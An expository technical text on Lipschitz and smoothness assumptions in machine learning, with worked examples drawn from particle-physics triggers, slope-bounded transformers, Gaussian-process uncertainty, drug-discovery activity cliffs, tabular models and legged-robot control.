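If a network's error at a training point is 0.1, its slope is at most 3, and the true function's slope is at most 2, then its error at a point x that is 0.2 away is at most 0.1 + (3 + 2) × 0.2 = 1.1. If the true function's slope could be as high as 200, the bound rises to 40.7. If there is no known limit on the true function's slope, there is no bound on the error at x, however flat the network is.

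de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, prove this bound and include noise. The error at x_i is then at most the gap between the network's output and the observed outcome, plus the largest possible noise.

The envelope limits the error of any prediction, as it did for the straight line fitted to the flats, so once we have the network's prediction at x, we no longer need the network's own slope limit. That limit matters for guarantees made in advance for every input in a region.

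Tightening that limit helps only while the network can still fit the training data. In the example, lowering L_net from 3 to 2 cuts the bound from 1.1 to 0.9 if the training error stays at 0.1. But if the true values at the training inputs range from 0 to 4, a network with slope 0 must be wrong by at least 2 at one of them.

One can also let training choose the slope. De Oliveira and colleagues look for the least steep function that passes within a tolerance ε of every observation, where ε is at least the largest possible noise. The truth itself passes this test, so the least steep function cannot be steeper than the truth. If no input is farther than h from an observation, the error is everywhere at most

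2(L_true·h + ε).

For L_true = 2, h = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 0.9. A large enough neural network can come arbitrarily close to it, though fitting the data while keeping the slope small can take many more weights than fitting the data alone. The method doesn't need L_true, but L_true is needed to calculate the numerical guarantee and cannot be determined from the observations.

Limiting the slope restricts classifiers less than regression networks. A classifier picks the highest score, and dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so any classifier whose scores have a limited slope can be rescaled to slope 1. A regression network can't be rescaled this way because that would change its predictions.

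### Limits set by particle physicists

The LHCb experiment at CERN uses slope-limited networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. Its detector produces about 5 terabytes of data per second, and the selection system, called the trigger, has to discard most of it immediately. These decisions are irreversible, so the physicists want guarantees about how the networks behave. *Robust & Monotonic Neural Networks for Particle Physics & Beyond* (Williams, 2023) describes how they obtain these guarantees.

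Before training, experts decide what size of change in each feature could be meaningful and set the slope limit for that feature accordingly. Because a detector measures every quantity with limited precision, two collisions whose readings differ by much less than that precision are nearly indistinguishable, so their chances of containing the particles sought should be nearly the same. The limit therefore reflects how the true probability should behave, as well as constraining the network.

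The network's output can change by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the features it receives. This limit is fixed, so the physicists limit the score's sensitivity to each feature by rescaling the feature before it enters the network. As a hypothetical example, suppose a change of 0.1 picoseconds in a particle's lifetime should move the score by at most 0.05. Multiplying lifetimes by 0.5 turns that change into 0.05, which can move the score by no more than 0.05. To enforce the network's limit, the training program checks each column of each weight matrix and, if the absolute values in a column add up to more than 1, divides the column by their sum.

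For some features, such as lifetime, a higher value should never lower the score, and the slope limit also makes this easy to guarantee. The network's slope in a rescaled feature is at least −1, so adding that feature to the network's output makes the total slope at least 0. This holds even in regions without training data.

LHCb adopted these networks for the main trigger selections of Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. Williams reports that the physicists used domain knowledge to limit all the input features, and required the score to rise with lifetime and with momentum across the beam. Very small networks of the same design also beat the best existing models on several public benchmarks where the prediction should only rise or only fall as certain features increase.

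Williams notes that a slope limit can interfere with common training losses, which push a classifier's scores towards fixed targets such as −1 and +1. If the limit makes those targets unreachable, training can produce a worse boundary between the classes than the best one the network could represent. In an artificial example with two cleanly separated classes, training with the usual losses failed to produce a perfect slope-limited classifier, even though one existed. Williams suspects this seldom matters in practice, since the analyst chooses the limit.

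### Smoothness without a constraint

Ordinary training already favours smooth functions to some extent. Suppose, for example, that a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is fitted to a single observation, the value 2 at the input (1, 1). Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, including (1, 1), with a slope of 1.4, and (11, −9), with a slope of 14.2. Gradient descent with small steps, starting with both weights at zero, changes them by the same amount at each step because both features equal 1. It therefore ends at the weights (1, 1), which give the least steep function that fits.

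Deep networks are harder to analyse, but de Oliveira and colleagues recount a similar explanation for why networks with far more weights than observations often predict well. A larger class contains smoother functions that fit the data, and something about the class or the training algorithm favours them. This tendency can make networks predict less well on irregular tabular data.

The experiments by Khan and colleagues show how limited the effect is. When they set the limit L to about 0.7 or more, the penalty was almost inactive, so ordinary training already kept the stretch between random neighbours below that limit. Yet the same kind of network, trained without a penalty, lost nearly all its accuracy on digits when an attacker chose the change to the input. Ordinary training produced functions that were smooth in most directions and steep in a few, and it provides no number to use as L_net.

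### Transformers

The slope of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is harder to limit because its standard components have no upper limit on their slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, names two such components, attention and layer normalisation.

Attention replaces the content at each position in a text with a weighted average of the contents at all positions, and the weights depend on products of those contents. Suppose two positions hold the single numbers M and δ. In the simplest version, the new number at the second position is

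w·M + (1 − w)·δ, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−(δM − δ²))).

At δ = 0 its slope with respect to δ is M²/4 + 1/2. That is 25.5 for M = 10 and 2,500.5 for M = 100, so no single limit on the slope holds for every input.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (1, 1.001) into (−1, 1), and (1.001, 1) into (1, −1). The inputs are 0.0014 apart and the outputs are 2.8 apart, so the distance grows by a factor of 2,000. This factor increases without limit as the numbers in the list get closer together.

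Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and redesigned the other parts. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so a block with slope 1 can double the bound on the network's slope, and twelve such blocks can raise it to 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues instead used a weighted average, giving the input weight (N − 1)/N and the output 1/N in a network of N blocks, so blocks with slope 1 leave the bound at 1. They also changed the scaling inside attention so that its slope is bounded as long as its inputs are. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that stretched its inputs too much.

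They trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text and measured how often the models correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word).

| Slope bound | Accuracy | Largest internal number in a test batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 reached slightly more than half the accuracy of the standard model. To match the standard model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let each weight matrix stretch its input up to 16 times as much and train on four times as much text. With these changes, the bound rose to 10^264.

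This enormous number is a valid upper bound on the model's slope, not a measurement of it. The calculation first finds the largest values that each layer's weights would allow. It then bounds the slope of each attention block as if its inputs reached those values, and multiplies the blocks' effects together. Once the blocks are steep, the weighted average no longer keeps the product small. If each of twelve blocks has a slope bound of 100, each multiplies the total by 11/12 + 100/12, or 9.25, and all twelve multiply it by about 4 × 10^11.

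Real text comes nowhere near these worst cases. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal number in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, about a thousandth of the largest in the standard model. This doesn't determine the slope, because a function with small values can still be steep over short distances. But with a slope of 10^264, an input change of 10^−264 could change the output by 1, and the number formats these models use cannot represent changes that small. The true slope is probably far smaller than the bound, but nobody knows by how much. The bound is useless for practical guarantees because a radius computed from it would be practically zero.

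A model with a bound of 10 may lose some accuracy because a good predictor of text needs to be steep in places, since replacing a word with one of similar meaning can change which word should come next. The results don't separate this effect from the difficulty of training. On a much smaller task, predicting text by Shakespeare, a model with a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

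The constraints did make training more stable. The redesigned transformer trained without layer normalisation and other common safeguards, while the same design without weight limits failed during training.

Later work has not closed the gap. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for extracting and certifying parts of trained transformers, assumes slope limits because nobody can yet prove a useful limit of 1 for every block of a real model. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their billion-weight image classifiers because its slope is hard to control. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) addresses the theory of slope-limited designs. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of slope-limited convolutional networks, an older design for images. They considered the limits more useful for stable training than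 for certification.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Slope limits can also help a network give wider intervals for unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian process does this automatically, because its uncertainty grows with the distance to the observations. To use one on images, researchers use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then apply the Gaussian process to the features. Its uncertainty then depends on distances between features, which the network can distort.

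The worst distortion is feature collapse. Training a network to separate cats from dogs pushes it to give all cats nearly the same features, but doesn't push it to give other animals different ones. A picture of a fox may therefore get nearly the same features as the cats. Suppose the fox is 3 length scales from the nearest training image. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a prior standard deviation of 1 would have a standard deviation of almost 1 there. If the network shrinks that distance to 0.1 length scales, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 and the model confidently classifies the fox as a cat.

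A lower limit on the slope stops the network from moving distant inputs close together. The slope also needs an upper limit. If the network can stretch distances a thousandfold, an image that differs from a training example by 0.01 may end up 10 length scales away, and the model will treat it as completely unfamiliar.

Both limits follow from a design that Liu and colleagues used in 2020 in SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). Each block of the network returns its input z plus a correction g(z), and spectral normalisation keeps the slope of g at or below some number c. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their corrections differ by at most c·D, so the outputs are between (1 − c)·D and (1 + c)·D apart. With c = 0.1, ten blocks multiply any distance by between 0.35 and 2.6. The fox then stays at least 1.05 length scales from the cats, and the remaining standard deviation is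 at least 0.82.

SNGP then replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It makes each prediction with one pass through a single network, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks.

The lower limit exists only if c is below 1. With c = 1, the correction can be g(z) = −z, and the layer then maps every input to zero. The limit also fails wherever the network reduces the number of features, because no continuous function can map all points of a 784-dimensional space to distinct points in 16 dimensions. The network may still preserve distances between real images if they occupy only a small part of that space, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

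Slope limits also preserve only the distance measure used on the inputs, and Khan and colleagues note that pixel-by-pixel distance is not meaningful for images. By this measure, a photograph can be farther from a copy of itself shifted sideways by a few pixels than from a picture of something else. A network that preserves such distances may assign high uncertainty to harmless changes and low uncertainty to important ones.

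In 2022, Janis Postels and colleagues tested several methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network. The methods were good at detecting inputs from a different source than the training data, but their predicted probabilities became unreliable when the inputs drifted gradually away from the training data. Postels and colleagues concluded that this undermined the methods' practical use.

The design has since spread to other problems. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, predict thousands of related quantities at once, such as climate readings for more than 10,000 outputs. The network that feeds their Gaussian process uses the same combination of added corrections and spectral normalisation, which they found important for accuracy on new data. They quote only the upper limit on the slope, (1 + c)^l for a network with l layers.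 This limit keeps similar inputs from moving far apart, but preventing different inputs from collapsing together would also require c to be below 1.

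## When the true function is not smooth

Every guarantee so far requires the true function f* to be at least as smooth as the analyst assumed. When it isn't, the consequences depend on how the assumption fails.

If the slope bound is too small, the predicted range can be narrow and exclude the true value. In the three-point example, the range at x = 2 stopped at 1, but the true value was 1.5. Similarly, Gaussian processes with too smooth a kernel missed the peak of a curve almost every time. If the bound is too large, the range contains the true value but can be too wide to be useful. If the firm allowed average prices to change by 32,000 euros per square metre, ten times the true limit, the known averages at 90 and 110 m² would put the average at 100 m² between −1,200 and 598,800 euros.

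A single bound also works badly for a function that is steep in only a few places. Suppose f* has slope 10 between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55 and slope at most 0.1 elsewhere. A bound that holds from 0 to 1 must be at least 10. With 2,000 readings and noise of standard deviation 1, the binned model then uses bins about 0.02 wide. Each bin holds about 43 readings, so the noise left in its average is about 0.15. In the flat nine tenths of the range, this makes the error almost four times larger than the 0.04 that bins 0.45 wide would have given.

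Steepness also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose two flats are 200 metres apart on opposite banks of a river, and their expected prices differ by 60,000 euros. The walk between them, over the nearest bridge, is 3 kilometres. The price changes by 300 euros per metre of straight-line distance, but by only 20 euros per metre of walking distance. An analyst who uses straight-line distance will average sales from both banks and misprice the flats on each, even if prices vary gently along each bank.

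### A jump that the average score hides

A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. Let f* be 0 for x < 0.5 and 1 for x ≥ 0.5, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predictor averages noise-free readings over a window 0.1 wide, centred on x. Its prediction is the fraction of the window to the right of 0.5, so it rises linearly from 0 at x = 0.45 to 1 at x = 0.55.

At the jump, the prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. More than 0.05 away, the error is zero. The error averages 0.25 within the affected tenth of the range, and so 0.025 over the whole range. A model that missed by 0.025 at every input would have the same average error, so a user who saw only that average could not tell the two models apart.

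With a window 0.01 wide, the average error falls to 0.0025, but the error at the jump is still 0.5. No continuous predictor can bring the largest error near the jump below 0.5. The true value is 0 just left of the jump and 1 just right of it, while a continuous predictor has nearly the same value v on both sides, so one of the two errors, v or 1 − v, must be at least about 0.5.

As usual, noise favours wider windows. With 2,000 readings and noise of standard deviation 1, the window with the lowest average squared error is about 0.08 wide, and the typical error is 0.11. Halving that error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 8 times if the function has a bounded slope. At the jump itself, the bias of 0.5 is about six times the standard error, so the ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true value there almost every time.

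Lipschitz interpolation does no better. Suppose the nearest exact readings are 0 at x = 0.4 and 1 at x = 0.6. The smallest slope bound that fits them is 5, which allows only a straight line between them. At x = 0.48 this line gives 0.4, but the truth is 0. A bound of 20 gives a range from −1.4 to 1.6 there, which includes the truth. But if the jump were at 0.41, the readings would be the same, and the range at x = 0.42 would be −0.4 to 0.4, although the truth there would be 1.

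### Activity cliffs in chemistry

Drug chemists rely on a smoothness assumption. They expect molecules with similar structures to act similarly on the same protein, so a few measured compounds can guide the choice of the next ones. They call the exceptions activity cliffs, pairs of similar molecules whose potency differs greatly, usually by a factor of ten or more. Chemists measure potency on a logarithmic scale, pK_i, where one unit is a factor of ten.

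Cliffs make predictions worse across many proteins. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 30 drug targets and scored cliff compounds separately from the rest. Its own model had a typical error of 0.757 log units on cliff compounds and 0.619 on the others, or factors of about 5.7 and 4.2 in potency. Fifteen of the 17 models did worse on cliff compounds, and the two exceptions were among the least accurate overall.

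Average scores can also rank models in the wrong order. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called CliffSplit, which puts one molecule of a cliff in the training data and the other in the test data. They applied it to QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules with properties calculated from quantum mechanics, and divided the test molecules into quarters by how strongly each one conflicted with training molecules. For all five models and all three properties tested, the error was at least 15 per cent higher in the quarter with the strongest conflicts than in the quarter with the weakest. The table shows the errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt, for one property, the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital.

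| Model | Average error | Mildest quarter | Steepest quarter | Steepest divided by mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GotenNet | 19.0 | 11.1 | 29.0 | 2.60 |
| ViSNet | 20.0 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 1.29 |
| MoleculeFormer | 21.3 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 1.32 |
| EMPP | 22.8 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 1.26 |
| Uni-Mol | 29.4 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 1.24 |

GotenNet has the lowest average error, but in the steepest quarter three of the other four models beat it. A chemist who works mostly with cliff-prone molecules would do better with ViSNet.

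A lack of similar training molecules doesn't explain the errors. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the closest training molecule typically scored between 0.57 and 0.59, and more than 80 per cent of test molecules had one above 0.5. However, the pairs that CliffSplit counted as cliffs on QM9 had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.11, so most were not similar by this measure. Part of the extra error may arise because molecules with unusual property values are hard to predict. A smaller dataset on lipophilicity, the tendency of a compound to dissolve in fat, gives cleaner evidence because its cliff pairs had average similarities of 0.66 to 0.78. There the error in the steepest quarter was 1.37 to 1.79 times that in the mildest, though the test had only 451 molecules. On the smallest dataset, with 67 test molecules, the ratio was below 1 for three of the five models, which is probably noise.

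### What counts as a cliff depends on the distance

Software often computes the similarity of two molecules from their fingerprints, which list marks for the small substructures each molecule contains. Suppose two molecules have 50 marks each and share 45. The Tanimoto similarity divides the shared marks by all the marks that occur in either molecule, which gives 45/55, or 0.82. The Dice similarity divides the shared marks by the average number per molecule, which gives 45/50, or 0.90. If a chemist counts pairs as similar at 0.9 or above, these two molecules can form a cliff under Dice but not under Tanimoto.

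In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of activity cliffs depends on the representation and similarity measure. They treat a cliff as a pair of compounds with a steep slope, meaning a large difference in pK_i divided by a small distance. The usual definition instead sets separate thresholds, a tenfold difference in potency (1 unit of pK_i) and 90 per cent similarity (a distance of 0.1). These thresholds give a limiting slope of 10. A pair that differs by 0.5 units at a distance of 0.02 exceeds that slope without differing tenfold in potency. They used the usual definition for their counts. From the same measurements on 1,924 compounds tested against a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, they found 142 cliff pairs with one fingerprint and Tanimoto similarity, 752 with a neural network's representation, and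 7,903 with another fingerprint and Dice similarity. Much of the difference probably arises because some measures place far more pairs above the 90 per cent cutoff.

They also used a comparison that doesn't depend on a cutoff. If similarity carried no information about potency, the most similar 1 per cent of pairs would contain 1 per cent of the large potency differences. Their fitted curve for the best representation puts that share at about 0.5 per cent for the virus protein and 0.9 per cent for the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of psychiatric drugs. For the receptor, the similarity principle is therefore barely better than chance except among the very closest pairs. With all fifteen combinations of representation and distance, large slopes were also more common for that receptor than on a smooth random landscape. Some of the roughness therefore seems to come from the biology, and a better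 distance would not remove it.

All six fingerprint methods assign distance zero to every pair of stereoisomers, molecules with the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. If one form has a pK_i of 6 and the other 8, no slope bound can hold between them. A model given only the fingerprint must predict the same value for both. If both forms are equally common in the data, its best prediction is 7, which is off by a factor of ten in K_i for each. The smoothness assumption can then appear to hold, because the gap between the two forms looks like noise around the conditional mean.

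The choice of distance can also reverse a comparison of methods. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, used 25 million pairs of molecules that differ at a single position to study at which positions changes matter most. One simple rule ranks a position higher when the rest of the molecule is smaller. This rule is almost perfect if only the change in potency counts, because chemists tend to attach larger pieces to smaller molecules. After dividing each change in potency by the size of the attached piece, the same rule ranks positions worse than random guessing.

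### Tables of data

Smoothness is also doubtful for tabular data, such as customer records with an age, an income and a postcode. A lender may refuse every applicant below a fixed income, and a tax may begin at a fixed price. Decision trees suit such rules because they repeatedly split the data at thresholds and predict a constant in each resulting cell, whereas neural networks tend to produce gradual curves.

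Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows. The ensembles beat the networks however much effort went into tuning. To find out why, they replaced each training label in the classification tasks with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which removed sharp local patterns that a model could otherwise learn. They left the test data unchanged. Even slight smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but barely changed that of the networks.

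Removing sharp detail did not hurt the networks' performance, so they were not using that detail. This suggests that the true functions had irregularities that helped prediction, and that the networks had missed them. Smoothness was only part of the explanation, because uninformative columns also hurt the networks' performance more than the trees'.

Neural networks have since overtaken trees on many tables by learning a different kind of prior. A tabular foundation model is a network trained once on a very large number of artificial prediction tasks. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the others in a single pass, without further training. Its designers choose the program that generates the artificial tasks, rather than a slope bound or a kernel. If some of these tasks come from random decision trees, the network learns a prior that includes steps as well as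 smooth curves.

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They trained the same small network on different collections of 40,000 artificial datasets and tested each version on 52 real classification datasets. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance that the model ranks a random yes above a random no, so 0.5 means guessing.

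| Source of the artificial tasks | Score on 21 datasets (TabArena) | Score on 31 datasets (OpenML) |
|---|---|---|
| Random neural networks | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| The same, plus trees | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL-v2, a richer existing generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Five families of functions, one per task | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Several families combined within each task | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Combined families, plus missing values, shifts and other complications | 0.819 | 0.825 |

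The five families range from step functions to extremely smooth ones, and include neural networks, several kinds of trees and Gaussian processes with a squared exponential kernel. Variety helped far more than adding trees to random neural networks. Bouadi and colleagues did not vary smoothness separately, so the table doesn't show how many rough tasks a generator should include. The scores near 0.5 are also partly due to the small training budget, since a full-sized model of the same type, trained on millions of tasks, performs very well.

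That full-sized model, TabPFN, ranked first on most of the 55 regression datasets in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (Gerber and Lloyd, 2026), which makes the case for smooth models. TabPFN needs a graphics processor. Among the eight models that run without one, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between smooth models and combinations of trees. The best smooth model, a sum of bell-shaped bumps of adjustable width, had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.47 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines trees. But XGBoost was the most accurate on more datasets, 16 against 12. It also did best on average when Gerber and Lloyd used all the rows of eight large datasets, which they had otherwise cut to 50,000 rows.

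When the smooth models and the tree combinations were about equally accurate on new data, the smooth models fitted their training data less closely in 88 of 101 comparisons. This suggests that they had memorised less noise.

Thirteen of the 55 datasets have outcomes that take only a few distinct values, such as ratings or counts. On these, the average rank of the smooth bump model worsened from 2.88 to 4.23. XGBoost, whose predictions are step functions, worsened almost as much, from 3.26 to 4.15, while a model made of smooth polynomials improved, so the smoothness assumption may not explain the drop. An outcome in whole numbers can also have a smooth average. Customers may give only one to five stars, yet the average rating can fall gradually as the price rises. Gerber and Lloyd acknowledge that they devised their explanations of these shifts after seeing the results.

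### Contact in robotics

Engineers sometimes deliberately choose a model smoother than the truth. When a robot's foot hits the ground, its speed changes almost instantly, so an accurate model must be very steep at the moment of contact.

Many walking robots choose their movements by planning. The controller uses a model to predict the result of a sequence of movements, improves the sequence, carries out the first part and then plans again. One way to improve the sequence is to compute how the predicted result changes with each movement and adjust the movements accordingly. The jump from 0 to 1 shows why this fails at contacts. Suppose the target output is 1 and the planner is at x = 0.47. The true function has slope 0 there, so the slope doesn't show that x should increase. The average over a window 0.1 wide has slope 10 at the same place, which correctly leads the planner to increase x,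 although the average's value is wrong.

Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, tested this idea on a four-legged robot. They trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state and added a penalty whenever the product of its layers' slope limits exceeded a set threshold. The smooth network's average single-step error was about 20 per cent higher than a standard network's (0.571 against 0.476). Yet it controlled the simulated robot better, succeeding in all five sideways-trotting trials while the standard network failed all five. With the planner that follows slopes, the results for a fast gallop were the same.

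The smooth network also helped a planner that tries random movements without using gradients. The true dynamics are therefore only part of the problem. Standard networks also add bumps where training data are sparse, and a planner can get stuck on them or exploit wrong predictions. The experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

With a very tight Lipschitz budget the network learned slowly, and with a loose one it behaved like a standard network. The main experiments used a budget of 10,000, though the network's actual slope is probably much lower. Each entry in the comparison is based on five trials, but the differences were large and the same approach also worked on a real robot.

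Moore and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a poor guide to how well a model will work for planning. Smoothness causes a systematic error at every contact, so a smooth model would be a poor choice for estimating how hard a foot strikes the ground.

### Repairs and what they cost

One way to handle a function that is steep only in places is to set a separate slope bound for each region, which Beliakov's software allows. In the example with slope 10 between 0.45 and 0.55 and at most 0.1 elsewhere, a single bound of 10 allows the values at x = 0.3 and x = 0.8 to differ by 5. With separate bounds, the limit is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 1.04. However, someone has to know where the steep region is, and data alone cannot supply a bound for any region, as in the example of the undetectable spike.

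If the function jumps at a known point, one can estimate each side using only the data from that side. Suppose a tax surcharge began at 100 m². The firm would then estimate the average price just above that size from the 50 sales between 100 and 120 m², instead of all 100 sales between 80 and 120. The standard error of the fitted line would rise from 3,000 to about 8,500 euros, because the estimate uses fewer sales and lies at the edge of the data.

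Local limits are also useful for robots that learn by trial and error. Their controllers often respond to tiny changes in sensor readings with large changes in movement, and the resulting jitter wears out parts. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, argue that a single slope limit can prevent the best behaviour because no one value suits every region. They limit changes in action only between states that could have followed from the same previous state, so the system's own randomness determines which states count as close. In one test on simulated tasks, this reduced a measure of jitter by 23 per cent for a lunar lander and 17 per cent for a hopping robot, with no clear loss in performance. However, because the limit is a penalty in training, it doesn't guarantee that any particular movement will be smooth.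 The supporting theory also assumes that the system responds smoothly to random disturbances, which isn't true when a foot touches the ground.

Another approach limits the average slope instead of the steepest one. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, define the local slope at x as the steepest slope between x and any other input, and average it over the input distribution. A single pair of inputs can make the maximum slope arbitrarily large but hardly affects this average if inputs near the pair are rare.

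The jump from 0 to 1 shows why they also need a second kind of average. At a distance t from the jump, the local slope is 1/t, because the closest input with a different value is just across the jump. The maximum is infinite, and so is the ordinary average, since 1/t grows too fast near zero. Their weak average multiplies each level s by the probability that the local slope is at least s, and takes the largest product. Here that probability is 2/s for any s above 2, so the product is always 2 and the weak average is only 2. The undetectable spike, with its slope of 1,000, has a weak average of about 1.

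Functions with a limited weak average slope are provably learnable without any limit on the steepest slope. But the proven bound on the learned function's extra error shrinks slowly as data grows. With one feature and n training examples, it is proportional to n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data, although actual learning may be faster. The bound also covers only the average error, which can be small while one region is badly wrong, as in the jump example. Nobody can be certain that a function has a limited weak average slope without knowing how often each input occurs. If flats near a price jump become more common on the market, the average slope rises although the price function hasn't changed.

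Trees with smooth pieces can handle jumps at unknown places. Gerber and Lloyd's version splits the data at thresholds, as an ordinary tree does, but fits a polynomial in each cell instead of a constant. It had the best average rank (2.77) on the 13 datasets with discrete outcomes and came a close second overall among models that don't need a GPU.

Large jumps are easy to locate. With 2,000 evenly spread readings, noise of standard deviation 1 and a jump from 0 to 1, a split misplaced by 16 readings, or less than 1 per cent of the range, fits the data better than the true one only about 2 per cent of the time. Small jumps are much harder to locate. For a jump of 0.25, the split must be misplaced by 256 readings, or 13 per cent of the range, for that chance to be as low.

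However, the tree divides the data. If it makes eight equal cells, each polynomial is fit to an eighth of the readings, and the noise in its predictions is about 2.8 times as large as if it were fit to all of them. The tree's predictions also jump at every split, even where the true function is smooth, so a planner that follows slopes could not use them.

A better representation can sometimes remove a jump. If the firm adds a column that records whether the surcharge applies, the price becomes a smooth function of floor area for each value of the column. This is the easiest fix when someone knows the rule that causes the jump. In chemistry the missing feature is usually unknown, and researchers try to learn it.

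Graph neural networks describe a molecule by letting each atom repeatedly combine its information with that of its neighbours. After several rounds the atoms' descriptions become alike, and two molecules that differ in one atom end up with nearly the same description. Kim and colleagues addressed this with a design that keeps a separate path for each atom's immediate surroundings. Its error on cliff compounds was 0.757, compared with 0.797 for the next-best graph network. A support vector machine with fingerprints, a much older method, did slightly better at 0.751.

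No representation in the study of cliff counts was sensitive to every kind of molecular change. The network MolFormer distinguished stereoisomers most consistently, while fingerprints were better at distinguishing molecules that differ by one small substitution.

One can also keep the representation and give cliffs more weight in training. Hu and colleagues give a training molecule more weight when its property differs strongly from that of similar molecules, and they adjust the extra weight during training according to the remaining gap. GotenNet's error in the steepest quarter fell from 29.0 to 24.6, and its ratio to the mildest quarter fell from 2.60 to 2.27, so most of the gap remained. On the lipophilicity data, one model's ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.25. The method needs enough measured cliffs in the training data and handles only one property at a time.

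The simplest safeguard is to test predictions near suspected jumps separately. For the jump at 0.5 and the window of 0.1, the absolute error averages 0.25 within 0.05 of the jump and is zero elsewhere, so a separate score for that band reveals the problem. The analyst has to score each side of the jump separately, because the predictions are too high on the left and too low on the right, and the signed errors cancel when averaged over the whole band.

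Such a test needs a lot of data when the noise is large. With a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 144 readings in the band for an average miss of 0.25 to equal three standard errors. Because the band covers a tenth of the range, that means about 1,440 new readings if they are spread evenly, or 144 if the analyst can take them all in the band.

In drug research, Cuccarese trained a model on the structure of molecules to predict at which position a small change would have the largest effect relative to its size. Its first choice was right for 53 per cent of molecules, compared with 27 per cent for guessing, which would let a chemist test about one fewer position per molecule. The ranking stayed better than random for molecules with unfamiliar cores and, by a smaller margin, for compounds published after the training data. Predictions of which change to make at a given position were weak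 on familiar chemistry, and for unfamiliar cores they tended to rank the changes in the wrong order. Cuccarese therefore recommends making two or three very different changes at each suspect position.
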